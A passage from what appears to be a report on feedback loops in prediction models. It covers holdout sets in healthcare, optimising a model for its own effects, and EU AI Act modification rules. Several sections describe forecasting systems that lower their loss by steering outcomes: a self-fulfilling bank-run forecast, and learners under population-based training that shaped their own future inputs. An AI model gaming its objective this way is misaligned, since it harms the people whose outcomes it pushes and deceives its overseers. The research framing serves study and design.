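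One estimation method gives a best holdout size of 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), or about 2.6% of the pregnancies. A more flexible method gives 13,313, or about 3.3%. The expected number of cases over the five years is 8,172 with the first method and 8,164 with the second, so the exact size seems to matter little. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend around 10,000 in the version of the paper they published in 2025.

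The figures also give a rough idea of the harm to the held-out women. The 2023 paper gives the rate of pre-eclampsia without the score as 2.2% in one place and 2.35% in another. At those rates, 400,000 pregnancies would lead to 8,800 to 9,400 cases, so using the score with a holdout set would prevent about 630 to 1,230 of them. Among the 10,271 held-out women, the lack of a score would cause about 17 to 32 extra cases.

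This is more an illustration than a plan for a real health service. The original patient data are not public, so the team used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with sample size. Another developer could use *OptHoldoutSize*, the team's software package, to repeat the calculation on real records.

### The argument for withholding a score

The 17 to 32 women would have a reasonable complaint. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that a holdout set "appears ethically tenuous", but argue that in many circumstances it is unethical not to use one. Their argument has this structure:

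1. Baseline risk drifts, so the score has to be updated.
2. Updating it without a holdout set produces wrong scores for the whole population.
3. A holdout set confines the loss to a small group.
4. A holdout set is therefore permissible, and may be required.

Drift is common, but a hospital should not assume it has happened. If baseline risk has stayed the same, keeping the old version harms nobody. A hospital can't tell from ordinary records whether the risk has changed, because they show only outcomes that the score has already influenced. It could start with a small holdout set to test for drift, and enlarge the set only if the old version no longer fits.

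In the journal version, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use a deliberately exaggerated example to show the danger of updating without a holdout set. They imagine a group of women with a 60% risk of pre-eclampsia under ordinary care. The score leads doctors to give nearly all of them aspirin, and the risk falls to 2%. A naive update then scores them at 2%. Their doctors feel reassured and do less than they would have with no score, so the risk rises to 70%.

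Naive updating still gives the right answer for people whose care the score never changes. There are also other ways to estimate baseline risk, such as recording staff responses and intentions. Liley and colleagues prefer closer observation of patients, or fixed rules for responding to each score, and recommend a holdout set when neither is possible, which may be often. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) points out that most UK healthcare settings lack the digital infrastructure to record what doctors do in response to a score.

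For the fourth version of Public Health Scotland's SPARRA score, the developers proposed a simpler alternative, which was to use the higher of the existing score and the refitted one. On the ward where naive updating cut a score from 0.5 to 0.1, this rule would have kept it at 0.5. But the score would also stay at 0.5 if the baseline risk really fell to 0.3. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say the method does not generalise.

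### Does the loss stay within the group?

A holdout set works only if its members receive ordinary care. As in a trial, staff may apply what they have learned from the score to people who don't have one. If a midwife offers aspirin to held-out women she thinks ASPRE would flag, the women benefit, but their records no longer show what care was like before ASPRE.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that if such learning lasts, it is another form of drift. This is a good answer for retraining, because a doctor today needs to know the risk to a patient under the care that today's staff, with what they have learned, would give without a score. It is less satisfactory for measuring the system's effect, because the comparison group has also received part of the benefit. The opposite can happen too, if staff who have come to rely on an alarm get worse at spotting deterioration without it.

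One remedy is to assign different staff to the two groups, or to hold out whole hospitals. If whole hospitals are held out, all patients in a hospital receive the same standard of care, and no doctor has to ignore a score for one patient while using it for the next. But Chislett and colleagues warn that this creates a "postcode lottery", and that a few hospitals may not represent the country.

In a small population, it is hard to confine the loss to a small share of patients. In the earlier example, a clinic with 100 patients would have to hold out about a third of them. A large hospital has the same problem if it wants reliable scores for a rare condition. Several clinics could pool their patients, but only if ordinary care is similar in all of them.

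### Consent and known benefit

Even if a holdout set reduces total harm, that alone does not entitle a hospital to impose the remaining harm on people who have not agreed to it. Doctors owe a duty to each patient, and a held-out patient gives up a benefit for the sake of others.

Asking for volunteers would respect that patient's choice, but volunteers differ from other people. A developer can balance the group by age or sex, but not by traits that nobody recorded. Chislett and colleagues conclude that a model trained on volunteers may work badly for everyone else, and that groups who volunteer more often would also bear more of any harm. UK hospitals do not need a patient's consent to use a prediction model in her care, and do not necessarily need it to train one on her records. Chislett and colleagues think withholding a score may still ethically require consent, because it is done to benefit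 others.

Being honest with patients is a separate problem, because a patient who knows that a score exists will expect her doctor to use it. A hospital could announce that it withholds the score from about one patient in 40, explain why, and let people opt out. If few patients opted out, the bias would probably be smaller than if the group were made up of volunteers.

Clinical trials usually rely on "equipoise", meaning that experts don't know which treatment is better, so no patient is knowingly given a worse one. Chislett and colleagues argue that a holdout set can't normally be defended this way. If the score is known to help, the held-out patients are worse off without it, and if it is known to be useless, the hospital should stop using it. They instead justify the holdout set as a way to restore the benefit of an existing score, which decays over time.

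Often, nobody has tested whether the system helps. Chislett and colleagues allow for equipoise (uncertainty about whether a score helps) when it is first deployed, but each retrained version is also new. A hospital that has never run a trial of its alarm cannot be sure that patients without it lose anything. That makes a holdout set easier to defend, and the hospital can use it to test whether the alarm helps.

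### When minutes matter

Chislett and colleagues compare two systems to show how much the case for a holdout set depends on the setting. SPARRA produces a new score for the coming year once a month. A family doctor knows much else about the patient, and the harm from a missing score is likely to be small and slow. They think a holdout set can be justified in a setting like this, even without consent.

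The Epic Sepsis Model, by contrast, estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff automatically. A missed alert could lead to a patient's death, and patients this ill are in no position to consent. The paper considers a holdout set here a "gross violation" of research ethics, with or without consent.

The formula for the total cost can reflect this judgement. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that if it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score, k₁ is infinite and the best holdout size is zero. The hospital must then accept a less accurate model. They suggest that a holdout set is easier to accept for tooth decay and minor sexually transmitted infections.

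A holdout set tends to be most needed where it is hardest to justify, because an alarm that helps patients more also distorts the records more, and patients in the holdout set lose more by going without it. If a hospital already has good evidence that an alarm like the one on the imaginary ward helps, it should use other methods, such as recording staff intentions or randomising alerts close to the threshold.

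Outside medicine, leaving someone unscored can harm others instead of that person. Someone without a fraud score may escape an inspection, which harms the benefits office. But a pupil without a dropout score may miss out on help, as a patient would.

### Rotation, staggered rollout and pauses

A hospital can choose when people go without the score, as well as how many. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose rotating the holdout set by drawing a new random group for each update. This spreads the burden, and it suits pregnancy because a course of aspirin ends with the birth. It suits long-term illness less well, because a patient whose high score led to a new prescription last year may still be taking the drug when she joins this year's holdout set, so her record still reflects the system's effect. The team's analysis does not explicitly model such lasting effects.

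A permanent holdout set avoids this carry-over, but it leaves the same people without the system for years. A compromise would be to keep each group long enough for earlier effects to fade, and to train only on records collected after that.

A staggered rollout burdens patients less. Sites start using the system in random order, and those still waiting provide the comparison. Chislett and colleagues report that researchers used this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, when Welsh primary care introduced a model that predicts emergency admissions. The design suits a launch because a health service may be unable to train all its staff at once anyway. But the comparison group disappears when the last site joins. Staggering a later update compares the new version with the old one, so it measures the effect of retraining but not baseline risk.

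A third option is to switch the system off briefly for everyone. With 80,000 pregnancies a year, a pause of about 47 days would cover 10,271 women, as many as the holdout set. Everyone who came in during the pause would be treated alike, and no doctor would have to ignore one patient's score. But all the women would come from one season, and there would be no group with scores from the same period to compare them with. Several shorter pauses, on randomly chosen dates at different hospitals, would reduce both problems. On a ward with an alarm that saves lives, a pause is as hard to justify as any other holdout set, and it leaves every patient without the alarm at once.

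### Research or routine maintenance?

Whether a holdout set needs review by a research ethics committee depends partly on its purpose. Chislett and colleagues distinguish it from a clinical trial because it is meant to keep a model accurate rather than to produce knowledge. On that view, using a holdout set is like recalibrating a laboratory instrument. But they also note that a random holdout set can be used to measure whether the model improves outcomes, and a hospital that used it this way would in effect be running a trial.

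Some evaluations of AI in hospitals fall outside research law. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice With Decubitus Risk Prediction Alerts* describes a pilot evaluation of alerts for pressure ulcers. The ethics committee of the Erasmus University Medical Center decided that the Dutch act on medical research with human subjects did not apply to the pilot and that the researchers did not need informed consent. This decision is a weak precedent for a holdout set, because the pilot evaluated how the alerts worked in practice and did not depend on withholding them from a random group.

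Purpose alone should not decide whether a plan needs outside review, because a patient who goes without an alert faces the same risk whether the hospital calls it research or maintenance. If a hospital uses a lottery to withhold something that probably helps, there is good reason for people outside the development team to review the plan, even where the law does not require it. They would need to see the expected harm to each held-out patient, which patients the lottery must exclude, and the level of harm at which the hospital will end the lottery. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend that developers plan how they will update a score before they deploy it, which is also when a review can still change the design.

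## Building the effect in, and the risk of steering

A holdout set keeps a system's own effect out of the next version. A developer can instead build the effect in by choosing the optimal model, which is the one with the lowest loss after people have reacted to it.

### Fitting the response first

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) describe a two-stage method in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. The developer first deploys several models and fits a curve that relates each model to the data that followed. She then uses the curve to calculate the loss any other model would have, and picks the model with the lowest loss. The second stage takes only computing time, so nobody is subjected to more versions of the system.

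On the ward with a baseline risk of 0.5, the outcomes under the first two versions are enough to recover the straight line from earlier, in which the share who go into shock is 0.5 − 0.8 × score. The expected squared loss of any score s is then

share × (1 − s)² + (1 − share) × s² = 0.5 − 1.8s + 2.6s²

This is lowest at 0.346, the optimal score. Retraining would have converged to 0.278.

The gap can be much larger. Miller and colleagues construct a problem in which retraining reliably converges to the worst model available. They also tested their method on a simulated bank whose applicants change their finances to get a better credit score, and it needed a few thousand samples. A method that makes no assumptions about how applicants respond, and instead tries nearby models and moves towards the better ones, had not finished after a million.

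The weakness of the two-stage method is that the curve may have the wrong shape. Lin and Zrnic (2023) prove in *Plug-in Performative Optimization* that the extra loss is at most twice the sum of two errors, one from the wrong shape and one from limited data. Four times as much data roughly halves the second error but does not reduce the first. A method that assumes no shape avoids the first error, but its guarantee improves very slowly with more data. For a model with 20 parameters, halving the guaranteed error takes about two million times as much data.

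A slightly wrong curve may do little harm. Lin and Zrnic use the example of a coin that lands heads more often when the prediction is higher. If the chance of heads is 0.5 + 0.1s + 0.1s², where s is the prediction, and the developer fits a straight line, the method picks 0.635, while the best prediction is 0.634.

Thresholds are more dangerous. Suppose 30% of patients go into shock if the team stays away and 10% if it comes. The developer tries scores spread evenly from 0% to 100% and fits a straight line to the outcomes. If the team comes for scores of 20% or more, the method picks a score of 24%, and the patients get treatment. If the team comes only for scores of 30% or more, the method picks 27%, and nobody gets treatment. The line fits the outcomes slightly better in the harmful case, so a good overall fit doesn't prevent this harm.

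To learn the curve, the hospital has to show staff a wide range of scores, some of them badly wrong for the patient. The result is also hard for anyone else to check. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that retraining a model on the data it produced is enough to show whether it is stable, but showing that it is optimal requires comparing it with every alternative, using the data each would have produced.

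### Help for the wrong patients

The main reason to accept these drawbacks is that a system that doesn't account for its own effect can send help to the wrong people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a medical model, reported by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk from pneumonia than other patients. Their risk was lower because doctors already treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had relied on the model and treated them less aggressively, it would have removed the cause of their lower risk.

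The retrained model made the same mistake in the earlier example of two patient groups, ranking the patients who respond well to fluids below those who barely respond.

Minimising squared loss with the effect included gives both groups a score of 0.375. This removes the wrong order, but the team still cannot tell from the scores whom to visit first. They can tell from the first-stage response curves, which show that the same score lowers risk nine times as much in one group as in the other. The argument about misallocated help is therefore a strong reason to measure the response, but a much weaker reason to then choose the model with the lowest loss.

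### How accuracy can reward a worse outcome

The objection to that second step is that it rewards steering. A system can lower its loss by making outcomes easier to predict. A good enough optimiser will find ways to do this, and the resulting outcomes may be bad.

If an outcome has probability p and the forecast is exactly p, the expected squared loss is p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. An accurate forecast therefore scores better when the outcome is more certain, whether it is almost sure to happen or almost sure not to.

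Miller and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is proportional to the prediction. Every model is then stable, and the optimal one predicts zero for everybody. If the outcomes were exam marks, the optimal model would correctly predict a score of zero for every pupil.

Steering can also do good. Krueger and colleagues mention a collision alarm for drivers, which changes its own data by preventing crashes. Here the outcome that is easy to predict is also the one people want. With ECMO, by contrast, the model with the lowest loss was the one under which every patient died. The loss function is the same in both cases, so a low loss doesn't show whether the steering is good or harmful.

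### Two honest forecasts of a bank run

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money.

Suppose that when the published forecast of a bank run is below 50%, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. When the forecast is 50% or more, they hurry to the bank and the chance is 95%. A forecast of 10% would then be accurate if published, and so would a forecast of 95%.

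| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 |

Both forecasts are honest, but the one that causes the run has roughly half the error. A developer who chose the more accurate forecast, taking its effect into account, would publish 95%. The bank would probably fail, and the forecaster would have an excellent record. Ordinary retraining that started from 10% would stay there, because it only moves the forecast towards outcomes that have already happened.

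More data cannot settle the choice, because each forecast already matches its own outcome. Someone has to judge who should bear which losses. If the bank is solvent, the run destroys it needlessly. If it is insolvent, some depositors may gain from an early warning, while a banking supervisor might want an orderly closure and no public forecast. These are policy questions, and being good at forecasting doesn't give the newspaper's engineers any special right to answer them.

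The choice between the forecasts depends on w, the weight given to a run, in the same units as squared error. The totals are 0.09 + 0.10w for the low forecast and 0.0475 + 0.95w for the high one, so the low forecast has the lower total when w exceeds 0.05. A developer who leaves the term out sets w to zero, which is a policy decision made without discussion.

### Why scoring rules do not solve it

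Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a better scoring rule for forecasts would remove the incentive. A scoring rule is "strictly proper" if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what she believes. Squared error and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper, but that guarantee depends on the forecast not affecting the outcome.

Without that assumption, the guarantee fails. They prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where exactly one forecast is self-consistent but another scores better. If people's responses vary smoothly and are drawn at random from a reasonably broad range, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, except possibly when it is 0% or 100%.

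For squared error and a yes-or-no outcome, the size of the distortion has a simple formula. At a best-scoring forecast between those extremes,

forecast − actual chance = slope × (2 × forecast − 1) / 2

where the slope is how fast the actual chance changes with the forecast. On the ward the slope is −0.8 and the optimal score is 0.346, so the score exceeds the actual rate of shock by 0.123. The distortion vanishes only if the outcome does not respond to small changes in the forecast or the forecast is exactly 50%. In the table above the response was flat on either side of the threshold, which is why honesty and accuracy coincided.

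The bank in the paper has a smooth response, with self-consistent forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%. The forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same squared error, 0.09. The best-scoring forecast is 100%, with an error of 0.054. It is harmful because it pushes the chance of a run to 94.6%, and false because that chance is still below 100%.

In simulations with squared error, Oesterheld and colleagues found that inaccuracies of more than 5 to 10% were common. For yes-or-no outcomes, they can design rules that make the inaccuracy as small as they like if the forecast's influence has a known limit. They prove that this is impossible for forecasts over more than two outcomes.

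Such rules have a practical cost. One rule with this property gives a reward of

e^(K × score) × (1/K + outcome − score)

where the outcome is 1 or 0 and K is a number the developer chooses. With K = 20, the best score on the ward is 25.6% and the rate of shock is 29.6%, a gap of 4 points instead of 12. But a small error for a patient at 90% risk then costs about nine million times as much as the same error for a patient at 10%. With limited data, the low-risk patients would hardly affect the model.

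Another option is to stop searching for the best score. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, repeated retraining, no-regret learning and prediction markets lead to forecasts that are self-consistent or nearly so. This counts in favour of retraining, because a method that ignores its influence on outcomes is not optimised to exploit it. But retraining could still settle on either 10% or 95%, depending on where it starts.

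### Whether training finds the incentive

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to steer "hidden" if it exists but the training method does not lead the system to act on it. They built small tests to find out which methods do lead a system to act on such an incentive.

In one test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the honest prediction is always zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round and easy to predict. In another test, a system can gain half a point now but will then lose a full point in the next round. The developers want it to consider only the present, so it should take the half point.

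Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. They failed more often when the team added population-based training, without changing the loss or the reward. This method runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had made their own future easier got better results, so the selection step copied them. Larger populations and more frequent selection led to more failures.

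Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, failed in three of five runs even without a selection step, although the team had set it to value only the immediate reward. It had picked up a correlation between its past and present actions.

The team also simulated a news service. Showing a reader a topic increased her interest in it, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster too. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit such an incentive. The team built the drift into these toy environments. The results show that selection can speed up the drift, but not how often this happens in practice.

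A supplier can carry out this kind of selection without an unusual algorithm, by running several versions of an alarm in different hospitals and keeping whichever has the best live accuracy. In the earlier radiotherapy example, the harmful rule raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.71, so this supplier would keep it. Nobody would have intended the harm, and inspecting the training code might not reveal it.

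Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner there gets the benefit. Context swapping reduced failures in the simple tests to nearly the normal level, with some exceptions, but did not work well in the news simulation.

### How much room there is to steer

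The danger of steering also depends on how much a system can influence people. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes measuring this as the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by altering its algorithm. When this value is low, the firm can do little better than fit its model to current data, but when it is high, the firm can profit by steering people. In the paper's theoretical model, monopoly and personalisation increase performative power, while competition and outside options reduce it.

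Suppose the ward's alarm has settled at a score of 0.278, with 27.8% of these patients going into shock. A score of zero would raise that share to 50%, and a score of 0.625 would lower it to zero. The score can therefore change the share by up to 27.8 percentage points, which is a lot of power. Competition will not reduce that power, because patients cannot choose a different alarm. The measure depends on what the system could do, so a hospital should worry about that power even if nobody has steered outcomes so far.

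A system with this much influence also has less reliable data. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study models that are trained on a sample of people who react to predictions and then used on everyone else. They prove limits on how much worse the model can do in the wider population, which loosen as more of the sample reacts. In the worst case, people in the sample make the predictions come true while people outside it do the opposite.

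They illustrate this with German employment records. Job centres may give training to people whom a model predicts are likely to stay unemployed, and the training changes whether they do. In a sample of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816 (3%) had a change in at least one recorded characteristic within 14 days. With 95% confidence, the model's logarithmic loss in the population would exceed its loss in the sample by at most 0.30. Of that, 0.01 came from the limited size of the sample and 0.29 from the people whose data had changed. For comparison, predicting 50% for everybody has a loss of 0.69.

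The 0.30 is a worst-case bound, so the actual error could be far smaller. The records also don't show that predictions caused those changes. Rodemann and colleagues present the exercise only as an illustration, because historical records of predictions are usually unavailable.

Rodemann and colleagues' trade-off between changing the world and learning from it applies to the two-stage method. A developer who steers strongly needs an accurate response curve, but the more the system changes its own sample, the less reason she has to trust that the curve will hold for new patients. They advise using the first model for predictions about new people and reserving the later, altered samples for estimating how the population will react.

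### Keeping the system indifferent

The opposite design gives a system nothing to gain from its influence. Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed one version, the "counterfactual oracle", in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. In this design, a random event sometimes erases the answer before anyone can read it. The system receives a score only when this happens, because its answer could not then have influenced anything. It therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

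For the bank, that forecast is 10%, provided depositors stay calm when the newspaper publishes nothing. For the ward, it is the baseline risk of 50%. Training on a holdout set produces nearly the same forecast, because the model learns only from people whose scores nobody used.

The drawbacks are also similar. If the hospital erases one score in a hundred, only 100 of every 10,000 cases provide feedback, and those 100 patients go without the alarm. The forecast also covers only what would happen without the alarm, so a manager counting intensive-care beds can't use it to tell how many shocks to expect with the alarm in use. It can also fail if one patient's alarm affects another patient's care, for instance if the team is busy with a flagged patient when an unflagged one collapses.

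*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more selective approach, in which the designer draws a causal diagram and decides which routes from the system's actions to its objective should count. On the ward, an alarm could get credit when fluids prevent shock, but not when shock goes unrecorded because staff measure blood pressure less often. To exclude that second route, the training objective treats the frequency of measurement as if the alarm had not affected it.

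This keeps the useful effect and removes one reason to cause the harmful one, but it requires a correct causal diagram and does not prevent the harmful effect from happening by accident. An alarm with no incentive to reduce how often nurses check on patients could still do so, and its objective would not penalize that. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them.

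The developer of a language model can likewise keep a signal out of the objective, for instance by not showing automated graders the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

### Scoring welfare instead of accuracy

A developer can put the desired outcome into the objective, which is a middle course between a system that exploits its influence and one that ignores it. Miller and colleagues suggest this for lending, where a bank may want a model that predicts defaults accurately and leads to few of them. The developer adds a penalty for bad outcomes to the loss function, then applies the two-stage method.

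The penalty has no effect on ordinary retraining, which treats the latest outcomes as fixed. The penalty is therefore the same for every candidate model and doesn't affect which one is chosen. A hospital that adds "fewer shocks" to the objective and then refits the model as usual will get the same model it would have got without the addition.

With the effect included, the penalty can make a large difference. The table covers the same two patient groups as before, with a penalty of 1 added for each shock.

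| Method | Score, treatable group | Shock, treatable group | Score, other group | Shock, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 32% | 32% | 36% | 36% |
| Squared loss, effect included | 37.5% | 26% | 37.5% | 36% |
| The same, with a penalty for shock | 54% | 12% | 42% | 36% |

The treatable patients now rank first, and if the groups are the same size, overall shock falls from 34% under ordinary retraining to 24%.

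However, the scores are no longer forecasts. The treatable group has a score of 54%, but its baseline risk is 60% and only 12% of its patients go into shock. On the ward with a single group and a baseline risk of 50%, a penalty of 2 produces a score of 62.5%, which is higher than the patients' risk under any circumstances. This score works because staff believe it, so if they notice the exaggeration and begin to discount high scores, the response curve changes and the calculation no longer holds. Clinicians also have a right to know that the scores are not probabilities.

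The hospital would also have to choose the penalty and account for burdens such as staff time and the side effects of treatment. If the penalty counts only recorded shocks, the system can reduce it by giving scores that lead staff to take fewer measurements and so record fewer shocks. Welfare is harder to measure than accuracy, so a badly chosen penalty may replace one kind of steering with another.

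For an alarm, it seems better to separate the forecast from the decision. The model would estimate baseline risk and how much a visit would lower it, and nobody would tune those figures to influence staff. A separate written rule would determine which patients the team visits and would include the explicit weights given to shock, staff time and side effects. The hospital could then change a weight without changing what a risk of 50% means.

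## Which changes to a system in use need approval

When a hospital keeps the forecast separate from the rule for acting on it, people can more easily tell which one an update changed. But a developer can change what the forecast measures without changing how the screen looks. Approval rules usually compare a changed system with a previously assessed version, so they catch this kind of change only if the comparison covers what the forecast measures.

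### Six kinds of change

The table groups possible changes on the imaginary ward by what they alter. Retraining usually changes both the data and the model's weights, while reconfiguring changes something around the model but not the model itself.

| What changes | Example | Effect on later records |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer refits the model on last year's patients | The new version learns from outcomes that the old one influenced |
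| Model weights | The developer fits a different kind of model to the same data | Different patients get high scores and therefore treatment |
| Threshold | The team comes at 25% instead of 20% | Patients between the two figures no longer get a visit |
| Prediction target | The model predicts baseline risk instead of observed risk | Every score has a new meaning, and staff may respond differently |
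| Response | An alert brings one nurse instead of the team | The same score prevents less shock |
| Holdout set | The hospital hides the score for one patient in 40 | Some records show what happens without the system |

Moving a threshold takes seconds but can have large effects. Suppose 100 patients a month score between 20% and 25%, and a visit lowers their risk of shock from 30% to 10%. If the hospital raises the threshold to 25%, about 20 more of them will go into shock each month.

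A change in the response affects the model at the next retraining. On the ward with a baseline risk of 50%, replacing the team with one nurse might halve the effect of treatment, from 0.8 to 0.4 times the score. With repeated retraining, the score would then settle at 0.5/1.4, or 36%, instead of 28%, although the patients were no sicker. A developer could avoid some of this by specifying the response along with the score, but Liley and colleagues warn that doing so may bring the response under medical device regulation.

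CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) proposes a similar way to classify changes under the European Union's AI rules. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported the project or gave input. Its list covers changes to the model, to the system around it, to safeguards such as safety thresholds, and to the organisation, such as who monitors the system. The list has no separate entry for the prediction target or for a holdout set.

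### The same screen with a different meaning

Suppose the screen shows a "risk of shock within six hours". The developer fitted the first version to records from before the alarm, so the number estimated

P(shock | readings)

Liley and colleagues point out that a version refitted on records from the first one's time in use estimates a different quantity:

P(shock | readings, with version 1 in use)

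Ordinary retraining has therefore changed the prediction target, although nobody decided to change it and the label on the screen is the same.

Retraining on a holdout set restores the original target, but it also changes the scores people have got used to. On the ward where repeated retraining has settled, each score is the patient's baseline risk divided by 1.8. Suppose the hospital lists every patient with a score of 20% or more for its morning meeting. The list then contains the patients whose baseline risk is at least 36%. If the developer switches to baseline risk and nobody moves the cut-off, the list will also include patients whose baseline risk is between 20% and 36%.

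The switch would also mislead the manager who plans intensive-care beds from the scores. For 100 patients with a baseline risk of 50%, the new scores predict 50 cases of shock, but only 10 occur.

Both versions read the same measurements and produce a percentage, so a routine software test would not detect the difference. A reviewer needs a written definition of what is being forecast, including the care the forecast assumes. The reviewer must also choose which earlier version to compare with. The percentage from the model trained on the holdout set means the same as the first version's, but the percentage from the naively retrained model does not. A reviewer who compares them only with the version now in use will reach the opposite conclusion.

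### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI in regulated products that need an outside assessment, as many medical devices do, and systems for certain listed purposes, such as hiring. Before release, the provider has to show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those for data, accuracy and human oversight.

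Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that affects compliance with those requirements or alters the intended purpose. In short:

substantial = unplanned and (compliance affected or purpose changed)

Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, but this may not mean repeating every test. CERRE notes that the Commission's general guide to product rules, which has a similar concept, does not require anyone to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

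Article 43(4) also says that changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that such changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly. A plan for "annual retraining on recent patient records", with no limits on the results, might appear to cover every version used on the ward as the score fell from 50% to 10% and rose back to 42%.

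Article 15(4) directly addresses feedback loops in systems that continue to learn. Providers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and must take suitable measures against such loops. This wording fits predictive policing, where skewed patrols distort the records, better than it fits the ward case, where the first version's score of 50% was not biased. Retraining went wrong on the ward because staff had acted on an accurate score and prevented most of the shocks.

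It is also unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if it stays fixed for a year until a developer refits it. Article 10 covers such a model more clearly, because it requires providers to examine training data for possible biases, especially where outputs influence future inputs. An unplanned change can be a substantial modification if it affects compliance with certain requirements, including Articles 10 and 15. Unplanned retraining that creates a harmful feedback loop could therefore require a new assessment even if the system's purpose stays the same.

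Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. A hospital that refits a purchased alarm could therefore become its provider. The same applies to a company that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, such as by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The original provider must then supply the necessary information and reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. That exception seems to be of little help to the seller of an alarm that was high-risk from the start.

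CERRE finds that the new provider has no direct duty to tell the original one about the modification. A supplier could therefore send out an update without knowing that a hospital has changed what the score predicts.

### Twelve months of job applications

CERRE applies the definition to the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later also uses it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are probably substantial if the initial assessment did not anticipate them.

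Routine retraining is a harder case. The retailer periodically refits the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and its accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. The purpose and the kind of data stay the same. If the initial assessment covered this retraining and its likely results, the retraining is not a substantial modification. Otherwise, the answer depends on whether the shift in accuracy affects compliance.

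CERRE thinks routine updates should generally stay outside the regime, because providers might otherwise avoid improving their systems. That concern is reasonable, but an update described as routine can still do harm. The retailer learns how well people do the job only if it hires them, and the current version influenced whom it hired during those twelve months. If the retailer drops all its older records, it loses most of its evidence about the people this version ranks low. It would do better to add some low-ranked applicants to the shortlist at random and weight their records, as a bank can do with blocked payments.

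### A cut-off moved through the settings page

In another variant, the retailer adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through an interface the vendor supplies. The code and training data stay the same, but different people now reach the shortlist.

The interface suggests that the vendor expected such changes, but legally they count as planned only if the initial assessment covered them. If the vendor assessed cut-offs between 60 and 80 points, moving the cut-off from 70 to 65 would be a planned change. Moving it to 40 would not, and might make the retailer the provider if it affected compliance. The vendor could prevent such a change by limiting the interface to the range it assessed.

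The cut-off also affects the next training set, because a higher cut-off leaves the retailer with less evidence about people the model ranks low. An assessment of only the current shortlist will miss this effect.

### A better score that upsets an alarm

CERRE's hospital example involves several systems from different vendors. One scores a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery. Another monitors the patient on the ward afterwards and sets its alert threshold partly by that score, making it tighter for high-risk patients. The first system's vendor recalibrates the score on a larger and more recent group of patients, as its change plan allows, and the score becomes more accurate for elderly people.

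Suppose the high-risk class starts at 10%, and one elderly patient's score falls from 12% to 8%. She is no longer in that class, so the ward alarm now alerts staff when her probability of deterioration reaches 30% instead of 20%. At 25% it no longer alerts them, even though the alarm itself hasn't been changed.

The recalibration may also reflect the alarm's own effects. If the tighter threshold brought help to elderly patients sooner, more of them survived, and the recent records make them look safer than they would be without that threshold. The new score then puts some of them in a lower risk class, and they lose the closer monitoring that had protected them. Neither vendor could find this feedback loop by examining only its own product.

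The surgical score's update was planned, and the alarm itself did not change, so neither system counts as substantially modified when each is assessed separately. CERRE leaves open how to apply the definition when the risk comes from the combination of systems. To address this, the change plan could list the other systems that use the score and require a test of the whole chain before release.

Small planned changes can also add up. If each update is allowed to move a group's score by up to 5 percentage points, four updates can move it by 20. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically reassess whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it warns that this would add to compliance costs. To catch gradual drift, the reassessment would have to compare the current version with the one that originally passed, not just with the previous one.

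### When the European rules take effect

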